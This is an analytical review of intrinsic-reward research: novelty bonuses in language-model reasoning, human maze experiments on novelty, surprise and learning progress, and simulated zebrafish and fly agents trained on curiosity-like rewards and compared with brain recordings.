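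### What counts as a state

Like game screens, a language model's texts almost never repeat exactly, so the novelty bonus depends on which texts the program treats as the same.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues show that defining states too narrowly makes tree search repeat work. In tree search, a program extends promising partial solutions and uses visit counts to decide which others to try. If a model can phrase a poor strategy in m ways and each phrasing has its own count, the program has to reject that strategy m times. They prove, for a simplified problem, that using separate counts eventually loses m times as much reward as using a shared count. Replacing exact counts with coin-flip pseudo-counts in both training and testing raised average maths accuracy from 27.8% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B.

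States can also be too broad, as when Dai and colleagues' solutions shared a few hash codes. Tang and colleagues had faced the same trade-off when choosing the code length for game screens. *ExTra* (2026) still uses one embedding per solution but measures the distance between embeddings, which keeps small differences that a hash can erase. The choice of hidden state also matters. In Tuyls and colleagues' selection test, averaging the hidden states of all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last token's alone.

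None of these measures reliably identifies a line of reasoning. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' search trees, similarity in pseudo-count correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.36) with similarity in meaning. After 16 updates on one branch, the pseudo-counts of branches with the same reasoning rose by 5.5%, while those of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. These changes are in the right direction, but the pseudo-counts still treat a reworded solution as partly new.

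### Exploring text the model wrote itself

None of the three 2025 papers draws on neural evidence. Dai and colleagues compare their method to curiosity in young children, and the other two papers draw on statistics and earlier machine learning. The formulas still connect them to the biological work, because a bonus that shrinks with familiarity has the same form for odours as for algebra.

A mouse that smells a new odour receives something from outside, whereas a language model solving a maths problem without tools produces everything it then reads. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's forward model would have nothing to learn, because the result of appending a token is already known. The language model can discover which of its own solutions the checker will accept. A search agent is closer to an animal in this respect, because the documents it finds come from elsewhere.

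Unlike animal curiosity, the bonuses also depend on success. Ogasawara and colleagues' monkeys sought out new pictures even though these never brought extra juice. MERCI and the method from Tuyls and colleagues give no bonus when every solution in a group fails, and the two-model method gives its RND bonus only to correct solutions. These bonuses mostly help a model vary solutions that already work, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge the bonus had to lead the agent to its first reward.

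## What drives people who explore an unknown maze

Engineers choose which intrinsic reward an agent works for, but researchers have to infer what reward drives a person. They watch someone explore, then ask which reward would have led an agent to make the same choices. This works only if the possible rewards lead to different choices, so the results depend heavily on the design of the task.

### A maze of ten pictures

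In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 adults to find their way through a maze on a computer screen. Each place in the maze was a picture with four grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. The participants saw all ten ordinary pictures and the goal beforehand but did not know how they were connected.

Seven pictures formed a path to the goal. At each picture, one disk led a step further along the path, one changed nothing, and two led to a group of three trap pictures. Only one disk in four led out of a trap, back to the start of the path. At each picture on the path, someone clicking at random has a 1 in 3 chance of moving forward before falling into a trap. Only one attempt in 3⁷, or 2,187, from the start therefore reaches the goal, and finding it takes about 10,000 clicks on average.

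The participants needed between 34 and 214 clicks, with an average of 118. They received no reward or sign of progress on the way. Even so, they got better at escaping the traps and choosing the right disks before they had seen where the goal was.

From the second search onwards, participants reached the goal in fewer than 20 clicks. After the fifth search, the researchers swapped two pictures on the path without telling the participants. The next search took 68 clicks on average, so they had to explore again but still used what they knew about the rest of the maze.

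### Rarity instead of a count

Xu and colleagues define the novelty of a picture as

N = −ln[(C + 1)/(t + 11)]

Here C is the number of times the person has seen the picture, and t is the number of pictures they have seen in total. The 1 and the 11 have the same effect as if the person had already seen each of the 11 pictures, including the goal, once. The table compares this measure with the usual count bonus.

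| Times seen, C | Total seen, t | Novelty, N | Count bonus, 1/√C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 500 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2.3 | 0.04 |

A picture seen five times out of five gets the same count bonus as one seen five times out of 500, but the second has a higher N because it is much rarer. A picture's novelty also rises while the person looks at others, somewhat like Sutton's bonus for neglected actions. If a picture always makes up a tenth of what the person sees, N stays at about 2.3, whereas the count bonus keeps shrinking. Xu and colleagues accept that their measure could also be called "rareness". Barto and colleagues' objection to equating novelty with low probability also applies to the measure.

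People often fall into the traps and seldom get far along the path, so they see the pictures near the goal least often. Seeking novelty therefore leads them towards the goal, even if they don't know where it is.

### Novelty as a reward, surprise as a learning rate

Xu and colleagues fitted the clicks with a model that learns two values for each disk, one for the reward it leads to and one for the novelty. The model learns both from temporal-difference errors, using novelty in place of reward for the novelty value. Like Agent57, it keeps the two values separate, so a person who finds the goal can stop exploring at once by giving novelty less weight.

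Surprise has a different role. The model estimates the probability p that a click will lead to a particular picture, and calculates

S = (1/11)/p

The 1/11 is the probability that someone who knew nothing about the maze would assign to each picture. The model then discards a fraction mS/(1 + mS) of its earlier experience with that disk, where m reflects how likely the maze is to change.

Suppose a disk has led to the same picture ten times, and then a different one appears, to which the model had given a probability of 0.001. S is 91, and if m = 0.1, the model discards 90% of its record. The old and new results now each have a count of about 1, so the model gives them about equal probabilities. With ordinary counting, the old result would still be ten times as likely. Surprise also makes the model learn the disks' values faster. In the fitted model, the learning rate is 0.06 after an expected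 result and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one.

This model explained the clicks better than 12 alternatives. It correctly predicted 51% of clicks in the first search, compared with 46% for the best surprise-seeking model, 36% for the best model that relied on optimistic starting values, and 25% for guessing. A surprise seeker prefers disks whose results it cannot yet predict, whereas a novelty seeker will click a disk whose result it already knows if that leads towards rarely seen pictures.

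Xu and colleagues also tested whether people were just avoiding the traps. They replaced novelty with a fixed penalty for the most common pictures, and the model fitted much worse. After the swap in the maze, models without surprise adapted too slowly to match the participants. The fitted model made little use of its map of the maze for planning and relied mostly on learned values, so the map served mainly to detect surprises.

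The researchers recorded brain waves during the task, with usable data from ten people. The voltage over the front of the head rose with surprise about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. It rose with novelty from about 200 milliseconds and fell with novelty between about 450 and 550 milliseconds. At around 300 milliseconds, novelty, surprise and the temporal-difference error for novelty each explained some variation in the voltage that the other two did not.

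The error for novelty is the most interesting of these signals, because a brain would need one to learn to seek novelty the way it learns to seek reward. But scalp electrodes cannot show which neurons produce this signal, and the recordings don't show that it influences what people click next.

### A maze with its own noisy TV

In this maze, almost any intrinsic reward would have helped people avoid the traps and reach the goal. Xu and colleagues suggested a harder test, in which people expect to find a second, better goal. Even after finding the first goal, they should then spend a long time in any part of the maze that is rich in novelty.

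Modirshanechi and colleagues ran this test in their 2025 experiment. The new maze had 61 pictures. Three were goals, which ended the search, and the other 58 had three disks each. Of those 58, six formed the path, two were traps, and 50 made up a random region. One disk at the fourth picture on the path led to a random picture in this region. Inside the region, two disks led to another random picture, and the third always led back to the path. The region resembles the television that distracted Burda and colleagues' machine agents, because people could change the picture but not control which one came next.

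Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the researchers told them that the maze might or might not contain randomness. But the path led to the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. For each person, the researchers chose at random how much this goal was worth. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding 2 francs, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. After the first search, the 2-franc group had a good reason to look for a better goal, while the 4-franc group had no reason to.

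During the first search, people spent less and less time in the traps and more in the random region. In later searches, people who had found less money took longer to return to the goal and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of losing interest over the four later searches, though the statistical evidence for this is only moderate. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, even though they had already found the best goal.

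The analysis may understate this because the researchers excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later searches. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, and they might have been the keenest explorers.

### Did people know the way back?

Participants might have wandered because they were lost, so Modirshanechi and colleagues asked them to draw the maze from memory. They gave each person a sheet with the pictures from the path and the traps, one picture from the random region and one that had never appeared. Each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal appeared in at least 75% of the drawings, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole route.

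Another 28% correctly linked the picture from the random region to the fourth picture on the path, and nobody linked the unused picture to it. Half of those who made the correct link had never made that move, so they seem to have understood that the fourth picture led to the region as a whole. Poor memory for the route is therefore unlikely to explain why people kept exploring.

### Which reward fits the clicks?

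The researchers fitted four models that differed only in their intrinsic reward. The first rewarded novelty, measured by how rare a picture was, as in the smaller maze. The second rewarded surprise, measured as −ln P, where P is the picture's predicted probability. The third rewarded information gain about where the disks led. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its starting values were optimistic.

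A simplified calculation shows how the rewards differ in the long run. Suppose someone spends half their time in the random region. Each of its 50 pictures makes up 1% of what they see and has a novelty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, however long they continue. The eight other pictures make up about 6% each and have a novelty of 2.8. Someone who cared only about novelty would keep returning to the region until all 58 pictures were equally common, by spending 86% of their time there. Surprise also lasts, because each random picture has a surprise of ln 50, or 3.9, while a familiar step on the path has almost none. Only someone seeking information gain would eventually lose interest in the region.

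Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the clicks of the remaining third, then repeated this with the other thirds. The novelty model predicted best for most people, and information gain came second. The order was the same in all three reward groups. The novelty model predicted over 40% of clicks in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Simulated novelty seekers also came closest to the participants on 43 measures of behaviour, such as time spent in the random region.

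The result must have depended on which parts of the maze people chose to visit, and when, as well as on their persistence. Surprise seekers are as persistent as novelty seekers, yet surprise fitted people's behavior worse than information gain did.

### The hope of a better reward

In the model, the weights on novelty and money can change after the first search and differ between the three groups. The fitted results suggest that hope of a better reward affects how much people explore, while novelty guides where they go. However, the model does not explain how hope changes the weights, since the researchers built this dependence in and estimated its size from the data.

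It is also debatable whether the 2-franc group explored too much. They knew that better goals existed and that the path had never led to one, so it was reasonable to search the random region, which had the most pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that continuing to search was rational, and object only to how much of the search took place in that region. But none of the four models includes reasoning about where a missing goal might be. A person who reasoned this way might return to the region for the money without finding its novelty rewarding. The 4-franc group provides better evidence that novelty is a reward, since they had no better goal to find, but they also explored least.

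The formula also matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect the same result with any measure of how rare a state is, including those that machine agents derive from density models. But Bellemare and colleagues turned their density model into a bonus of about 1/√n, which fades as the pictures in the region become familiar. The experiment did not test such a bonus, so it supports an attraction to rare pictures more strongly than it supports the count bonus.

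The model has 27 adjustable parameters, which makes it more complicated than most theories of behaviour. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a way to summarise thousands of clicks and do not claim that it reproduces how people think. Participants also lost only time by making extra clicks, and a fee for each one might have shortened their visits to the region.

### People who follow their own progress

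Other experiments suggest that people look for learning progress, which should keep them from getting stuck watching a noisy TV. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces this account of curiosity to artificial intelligence and robotics, so work in those fields has influenced research on people.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied 382 adults who guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. In three of the four families of monsters, the answer followed a rule based on the monster's appearance, and the rules ranged from easy to hard. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 guesses on each family, people made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test and let the rest do as they liked.

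People preparing for a test used 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for those without a test. Wanting to learn therefore led people to guess more about the one family they could not learn, much as the hope of a better goal led people into the random region of the maze.

Ten and colleagues then modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum of the person's percentage correct and learning progress over their last 15 guesses about it. Learning progress was the difference in percentage correct between the earlier and later guesses. For more than 70% of people, a model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either alone. People who mainly followed progress chose the random family less often than those who mainly sought out low scores, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%).

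Progress is hard to judge from so few guesses. If the 15 are split into seven and eight, the difference between the two scores on the random family has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so a chance difference can easily look like learning. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) also argue, in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, that the usual definition of progress may not be the best and that a version using absolute values solves the problem. An agent would have to average its changes in performance before discarding their signs, as in one of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs.

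### A game of hide-and-seek

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 adults played with three characters that hid behind a hedge. They guessed where a character would reappear, saw the answer, and could switch to another character at any time. Good guesses earned no reward. One character's hiding places were widely scattered, another's were close together but often moved to a new area, and the third was in between.

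People were more likely to stay with a character while their guesses were improving. When they switched, they preferred characters that were newer to them and ones on which they could expect to improve. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. People did not improve with the widely scattered character, and they liked it least.

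Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, repeated the game with 87 children. When the children switched characters, they too preferred those that were newer or offered more progress, and the size of the expected error made no reliable difference. Their decisions to leave a character were less consistent. Children who got better at the game tended to stay while they were making progress. Those who did not get better were more likely to leave when their progress was high, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

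These results conflict less with the maze experiments than they seem to. In the monster and hide-and-seek games, people could choose any option immediately, practise it, and see after every guess whether they were improving. In the maze, they had to travel through familiar pictures to reach rare ones, and they were looking for a place rather than practising a skill. The maze experiments also did not test learning progress directly. Information gain is closely related to it, but people may notice a rising score more easily than a change in their beliefs about 50 pictures.

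The monster game could reveal little about novelty because a family became familiar only when people chose it, so a measure of familiarity would mostly have shown that people repeat their choices. When Poli and colleagues tested both quantities, both mattered. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024) go further in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, arguing that "novelty" covers several different things and that signs of useful learning have better support as a cause of curiosity.

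### Mazes that suit novelty seekers

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find out when each reward works best. They generated mazes of linked states, most with 100 states, and varied the number of traps, branches, shortcuts and random areas. They then measured how quickly agents found every state, how accurately they learned where actions led, and how evenly they spread their visits.

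Agents seeking novelty spread their visits most evenly. Agents seeking information gain usually did best at finding every state and learning the connections. But when many actions led into a trap, agents seeking novelty found new states faster, because an agent seeking information gain is driven to try every action at least once and so keeps falling into the trap.

Novelty seekers were among the best at finding every state in a maze with a single path and a trap, like the one Xu and colleagues used, but among the worst when the same number of states formed a branching tree. A novelty seeker may take a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action, and so miss the branch that action leads to. Gruaz and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the 2021 experiment in a branching maze. If people still sought novelty there, it would be harder to argue that they had just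 adopted the strategy that suited the maze.

The best reward also depended on when the prize appeared. Agents seeking information gain found it soonest when it was there from the start, but novelty seekers found it soonest when it appeared later without warning, because they never left any state unvisited for long. Sutton's program benefited in the same way when a shortcut opened in its maze.

An agent that sought both novelty and information gain came close to the best result in almost every maze and on every measure. This fits the hide-and-seek results, in which people responded to both novelty and progress. However, the best strategy for people may be different, because the simulated agents had perfect memories and planned ahead using everything they had learned, whereas the people in the 2021 maze seemed to plan very little.

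### When the past predicts the future

Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, ask what a learner should be curious about if knowledge is valuable only when it becomes useful later. Suppose a learner has met something h times, and its chance of knowing the right response is 1 − e^(−gh), where g is how easy the thing is to learn. If p is the probability of meeting it again, one more encounter increases the value of the learner's knowledge by roughly

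curiosity = g × p × e^(−gh)

If p doesn't depend on past encounters, this is highest when h = 0, so the learner should seek novelty. But if things that were common in the past will also be common in the future, p is proportional to h, and curiosity follows h × e^(−gh). This is zero for something new and peaks at h = 1/g. With g = 0.2, the learner should be most curious about things it has met five times, which it has a 63% chance of responding to correctly.

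Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco who normally has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a city they have never visited. If that person is about to move to Kakamega for a job, their past experience no longer predicts what they will need to know, and Kakamega becomes more interesting to them than San Francisco. In experiments that varied whether the past predicted the future, people's curiosity changed as the theory predicts.

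The theory suggests a reason why Ten and colleagues' test drew people to the random family. The test covered all four families, so how often people had met a family did not affect how likely they were to need it. In that case the formula favours whatever the learner knows least about, provided that everything seems equally easy to learn. The true g for the random family was zero, so a learner who knew this would have had no curiosity about it. But people have to estimate g from experience, and the more they expect a pattern, the longer they may take to give up.

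The same reasoning applies only loosely to the mazes. Dubey and Griffiths assume that a learner can choose to study anything immediately, and they leave out tasks in which one choice determines which others come next. Someone searching for a goal also needs only to believe that it might be among the pictures they have rarely seen, and doesn't need to predict the next random picture.

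## Simulated zebrafish and flies driven only by intrinsic reward

Researchers can also build a simulated body, train a neural network to control it using only an intrinsic reward, and then compare its movements and internal activity with recordings from a real animal. The network never trains on those recordings, whereas the maze studies fitted their models to people's clicks. If one reward produces animal-like behaviour and activity and other rewards don't, it becomes a candidate for what drives the animal.

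*Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* (2023) describes an early comparison between the behaviour of animals and that of a curious agent called Plan2Explore. The agent explored virtual versions of two standard animal tests, a labyrinth and a new object. It resembled animals in some ways but was far less efficient than mice in the labyrinth. Two later studies, both supervised by Aran Nayebi at Carnegie Mellon University, also used brain recordings. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) simulated a young zebrafish in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) simulated a fruit fly in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*.

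### Fish that give up swimming

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout the brain. Mu and colleagues recorded more than 200,000 cells this way for *Glia accumulate evidence that actions are futile and suppress unsuccessful behavior* (2019). They held each fish still and showed it moving stripes, which made it try to swim as if to hold its position in a current. In one condition, the stripes responded to these attempts as they would if the fish were moving forward. In the other, the attempts had no effect on the stripes, and the fish stopped swimming for a while, tried again, and stopped again.

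This behaviour depends on glia, cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. When swimming fails, neurons in the hindbrain release noradrenaline, and calcium then builds up in glia called radial astrocytes. Once the calcium reaches a critical level, the glia activate inhibitory neurons that stop the fish swimming. Mu and colleagues manipulated the glia and showed that fish do not reliably give up without them.

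Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, explain how the glia pass on their signal. Noradrenaline first makes the fish struggle harder. It also causes the glia to release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert to adenosine. The adenosine then helps activate the neurons that suppress swimming. A drug that blocks the glia's response to noradrenaline made fish less likely to give up but did not affect the struggling. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, had the same result.

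### Why the usual rewards settle on one habit

Keller and colleagues' simulated fish has six rigid segments and five motors. Its network receives the positions and speeds of its joints and a 64 × 64-pixel image, which it reduces to about the sharpness of a larva's eyesight. The researchers fixed the fish's head in front of moving stripes that did not respond to its movements, then trained it with four existing rewards: forward-model error from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation (RND), disagreement among three models, and γ-Progress, a version of learning progress.

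None of these rewards produced steady switching between swimming and resting. The agents tried different strategies early in training but eventually either swam all the time or stopped altogether.

The stripes drift in the same way whatever the agent does, so the agent has little to learn. A forward model soon predicts the scene during both swimming and rest. An RND predictor learns to copy its target on these few images, the predictions of several models converge, and learning progress stops. Once all four rewards have faded, they give the agent no reason to keep switching between swimming and rest. Keller and colleagues similarly argue that such rewards change too much during training to reinforce any strategy for long.

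They also blame the noisy TV problem for the failure of forward-model error and RND. That explanation seems less relevant here because the stripes move predictably.

### A reward that compares two worlds

Keller and colleagues' own reward is called 3M-Progress, short for model-memory-mismatch progress. It uses two forward models. The first learns in a more natural setting, where swimming moves the fish forward, and then stops learning for good. The second starts from scratch in front of the unresponsive stripes and continues to learn. At each step, the program measures the mismatch ε between their predictions and updates a running average of it, ε̂:

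εₜ = ‖new model's prediction − frozen model's prediction‖²

ε̂ₜ = 0.99 ε̂ₜ₋₁ + 0.01 εₜ

rₜ = |ε̂ₜ − εₜ|

The reward rₜ is high when the present mismatch is far above or below its recent average. (The paper prints the two weights in the second equation the other way round. The average would then follow the latest mismatch almost exactly, with none of the slow accumulation that the paper describes.)

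When the fish rests, both models predict that the stripes will drift past, so the mismatch is small. When it swims, the frozen model predicts that swimming will counteract the drift, and the new model predicts that it will not.

Suppose the mismatch is always 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and the average starts at 0. The first step of swimming earns 0.99. After 100 steps of swimming, the reward has fallen to 0.37 and the average has risen to 0.63, so the fish can earn about 0.63 by resting. Resting lowers the average until swimming becomes more rewarding again. This cycle can repeat forever because the frozen model never learns that swimming is useless.

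The example does not explain how long the fish should rest. The fish earns an average reward of 0.38 per step if it switches every 200 steps, 0.46 if it switches every 100 steps, and almost 0.50 if it switches at every step. This kind of reward therefore favours rapid alternation, whereas real fish stay passive for tens of seconds. Keller and colleagues attribute the timing to the averaging rate and the shape of the reward function, but in this simplified case something else would have to lengthen the rests.

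3M-Progress does not reward novelty, because the mismatch persists no matter how often the fish has swum without effect. It doesn't measure ordinary surprise either, because the mismatch can be large even when the fish's current model predicts the stripes perfectly.

### The match with neurons and glia

With 3M-Progress, the simulated fish was switching between swimming and resting by 10 million training steps. Its swimming effort around each switch also correlated better with that of real fish than the effort of agents trained with the other rewards did.

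To compare the network with the brain, the researchers averaged each cell's activity around the moments when fish switched, and did the same for each unit in the network. They paired every recorded cell with the most similar unit. The 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the variation that could be explained. It did better than the other curious agents, an untrained network, and a randomly drifting signal. It also did better than a simple controller based on the circuit that Mu and colleagues had proposed, although that controller has only a handful of signals to match with the brain's.

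The main patterns in the network also included a slow build-up like the glia's and a brief response like that of neurons that detect failed swimming.

These patterns are less surprising given how the reward works. Part of the network has to predict future reward, which depends on the present mismatch and its slowly changing average, so the network needs something like both signals. Keller and colleagues make the same point, comparing the mismatch to the noradrenaline neurons and the average to the glia. The conference version of their paper, also called *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), stresses that the agent trained on no behavioural or neural data. But the researchers knew about the experiment, and they justify the reward's two main features with examples from it. Their result shows that the proposed computation is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but it is weak evidence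 that they would have arrived at this reward without knowing about the experiment.

The brain comparison is also less demanding than "nearly all the variation" suggests, because one fish's brain activity around a switch predicts another's almost perfectly. An agent with one slow signal and one brief signal may match a large share of the cells. The untrained network and the random signal scored poorly, which shows that a smooth curve alone is not enough for a good match. But an agent that rarely switches has few comparable moments to average, so the brain comparison partly depends on the behavioural one.

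The 3M-Progress agent also had an advantage over the others, because only it had a frozen model from a world where swimming works. The researchers built that model by training a free-swimming fish with a reward for reaching a target and letting it rest there, so the fish was not driven by intrinsic reward alone throughout. Keller and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the frozen model learns only how actions change what the fish sees, whatever made it swim. Rewarding an agent for the frozen model's prediction errors would help to show whether the memory is enough or whether the running average is also necessary.

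In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* (2026), one of the researchers concludes that animal intelligence is "built on top of lots of biological priors", meaning built-in expectations about the world. The experiment supports this conclusion more directly than it supports the exact formula.

Chen and colleagues' drug experiments suggest a stronger test. Silencing the network's slow, glia-like units should stop the simulated fish from giving up, but the fish should still respond when swimming first fails. A good correlation does not guarantee this result.

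### Flies that turn in the dark

The fly study uses recordings from *Neural correlates of future volitional action in Drosophila* (Brezovec, Berger and colleagues, 2023). Brezovec and colleagues held flies by the head on a floating ball and recorded activity throughout the brain as the flies walked and turned in darkness. More than ten seconds before a turn, activity began to differ between the left and right sides of a region called the inferior posterior slope. The difference predicted the direction of the turn, which they interpret as a sign of long-term planning.

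Kutscher and colleagues tested 20 intrinsic rewards in a detailed simulated fly. Seven were forms of curiosity, three rewarded variety in what the fly sensed, and ten rewarded controlling what happened or learning distinct skills. Every tenth of a second, the network chose one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Fixed programs based on recordings of real flies then moved the legs.

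The simulated flies trained in arenas with obstacles and three sources of odour. The researchers then stopped all learning, put each fly on a simulated ball and set its visual and smell inputs to zero. Each network controlled its fly for nine 30-minute sessions, to match the recordings from nine real flies.

For every turn, the researchers used one statistical program to predict the direction from the network's activity 15 to 8 seconds earlier, and another to predict it from the fly's walking and turning speed over the same period. They scored each program by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for left turns and for right turns, on which guessing scores 50%.

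### Rewarding habits that can be told apart

The best match came from DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the program gives the fly's network a random number from 1 to 50, called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, doesn't receive this number and tries to work it out from what the fly senses. The reward at each step is

r = ln q(z|s) + ln 50

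where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill z when the fly is in state s. If the discriminator is only guessing, q is 1/50 and the reward is 0. The reward is 3.2 if q is 1/2, and 3.9 if the discriminator is certain.

The fly therefore gets more reward if its behaviour differs recognisably between skills. It might turn left often with skill 7 and walk straight with skill 12. A small bonus encourages it to vary its movements within a skill. Like 3M-Progress, DIAYN is not a novelty bonus, because the reward for a habit rises as the discriminator learns to recognise it and need not fall as the habit becomes familiar.

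The table compares DIAYN with real flies and some of the other rewards. NGU stands for Never Give Up, and MAX, which is related to disagreement, uses 32 forward models.

| Fly | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from brain or network | Accuracy from walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
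| γ-Progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| MAX | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% |
| Forward-model error | 0 | 14,997 | not scored | not scored |
| Disagreement | 0 | 62,288 | not scored | not scored |
| RND | 0 | 0 | not scored | not scored |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

Nine of the 20 rewards produced no turns or turns in only one direction, which left nothing to predict. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for finding an odour made 10,541 right turns and no left ones, so getting stuck in one habit on the ball is not specific to curiosity. The high score for MAX in the last column means little because it depends on four left turns.

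Kutscher and colleagues chose DIAYN as the best match partly because the ratio of the two accuracies is about 1.10 for both DIAYN and real flies. This comparison is generous to DIAYN because guessing already scores 50%. If the ratio uses only the accuracy above 50%, it is 1.57 for real flies and 1.30 for DIAYN. Never Give Up is much closer than DIAYN to real flies in its accuracy from network activity, but its ratio is below 1 by either method. It also turned less than once a minute, compared with about 14 times for real flies and about six for DIAYN.

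DIAYN also reproduced how much flies differ from one another. Kutscher and colleagues measured each fly's turning bias as the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns. The standard deviation of this bias was 1.90 across real flies, 2.27 across DIAYN's nine sessions, each with a different skill, and only 0.34 for the untrained network. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, while the population as a whole explores more widely.

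### Predicting a turn from a habit

If a fly nearly always turns left, its next turn is easy to predict, whether or not the fly has planned it. In the recordings, one fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. The researchers pooled the turns from all nine flies and tested the prediction program on turns from flies that were also in its training data.

Based on the published counts, always predicting each fly's more common turning direction would give a balanced accuracy of 61%. Predictions from brain activity reached 66.5%. If the program could recognise individual flies from their brain activity, much of its success might come from their habits. This calculation does not refute Brezovec and colleagues' claim that the signal predicts individual turns, because their own analysis used the difference between the two sides of the brain. Training and testing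 the program separately on each fly would show how much of the signal remains.

The same problem affects DIAYN even more. Its network receives the same skill number at every step of the 30-minute session. A program that can read this number from the network's activity can predict many turns without finding any plan. Body posture and movement predicted the turns with 79.1% accuracy, only three percentage points less than the network's activity did. For Never Give Up, posture and movement predicted turns slightly better than the network's activity did.

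Kutscher and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They suggest that the early activity reflects a continuing strategy rather than preparation for a particular movement, and that the same may be true of real flies. If so, DIAYN's success would be evidence against the idea that the fly plans each turn more than ten seconds ahead.

Another method, contrastive successor features, also held a skill for 30 minutes, but it reached only 52.7% accuracy and had a narrower range of turning biases. So what DIAYN learned matters too, not just how long it held a skill. But four of the other methods that use skills changed them every five or ten seconds when the researchers tested them on the ball. For those methods, activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn usually belonged to an earlier skill, so it could do little to predict the turn. A fairer test would change DIAYN's skill every five seconds too.

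The range of turning biases is also an uncertain target, because Brezovec and colleagues attribute some of the differences between flies to slight asymmetries in how they mounted each fly on the ball. Other studies have found that individual flies do prefer one side, but a simulated fly that matches the whole range may partly be reproducing the effects of mounting.

### A weak signal and a single training run

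Kutscher and colleagues also looked for a relationship between network activity and walking. In real flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of the inferior posterior slope correlates with turning speed, and the sum correlates with forward speed. The network has no left and right sides, so they reduced its activity to ten main patterns and searched all 45 pairs for the one whose difference and sum came closest to showing the same correlations.

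| Correlation | Real flies | DIAYN | Untrained DIAYN network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference with turning speed | 0.191 | 0.153 | 0.021 |
| Sum with forward speed | 0.429 | 0.413 | 0.113 |

The correlations for DIAYN and real flies are close, and the untrained network shows that the search alone does not produce them. But a correlation of 0.191 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in turning speed, and 0.153 for about 2%. Many different networks might contain a relationship this weak. The analysis also used only the eighth largest pattern in the network's activity.

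Each reward had only one training run. The nine sessions on the ball therefore measure how one trained network behaves, but not how much the result would change if training started from different random weights. A curious agent that learned to turn only right might have learned something else in another run. The ranking of the 20 rewards is therefore uncertain, although the gap between DIAYN and most of the others is large.

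The researchers also simplified several methods to run them all the same way. Their version of Never Give Up had one policy instead of 32, and its episodic memory could hold no more than 50 moments because training episodes lasted five seconds. Unlike the original, their RND agent did not count future novelty beyond the end of an episode. These choices make the comparison more uniform, but a low score might reflect the short episodes or the shared settings rather than the reward.

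### Different winners, and little to discover

The zebrafish study supports 3M-Progress but did not test DIAYN, and the fly study supports DIAYN but did not include 3M-Progress among its 20 methods. 3M-Progress might have done badly in the fly experiment, or better than DIAYN. Testing each reward on the other animal would show whether either explains more than the experiment that supported it.

The studies also share a supervisor, several authors and much of their approach, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The same team selected the recordings, adapted the competing methods and decided how to score the match. The fly study avoids one weakness of the zebrafish study, because DIAYN already existed and its inventors did not design it to imitate flies. But the team chose it after comparing 20 methods on the same recordings, so data from new flies would provide a cleaner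 test.

Neither experiment gives an animal much chance to seek novelty. The zebrafish sees the same stripes over and over, and the fly walks on a ball in darkness. The simulated flies trained with changing sights and smells, but the researchers compared them with real flies only after removing both. An RND agent that never turns on the ball might still explore well in an arena. Its failure shows that it does not walk like a fly in the dark, but is weak evidence about whether flies seek novelty when it is available.

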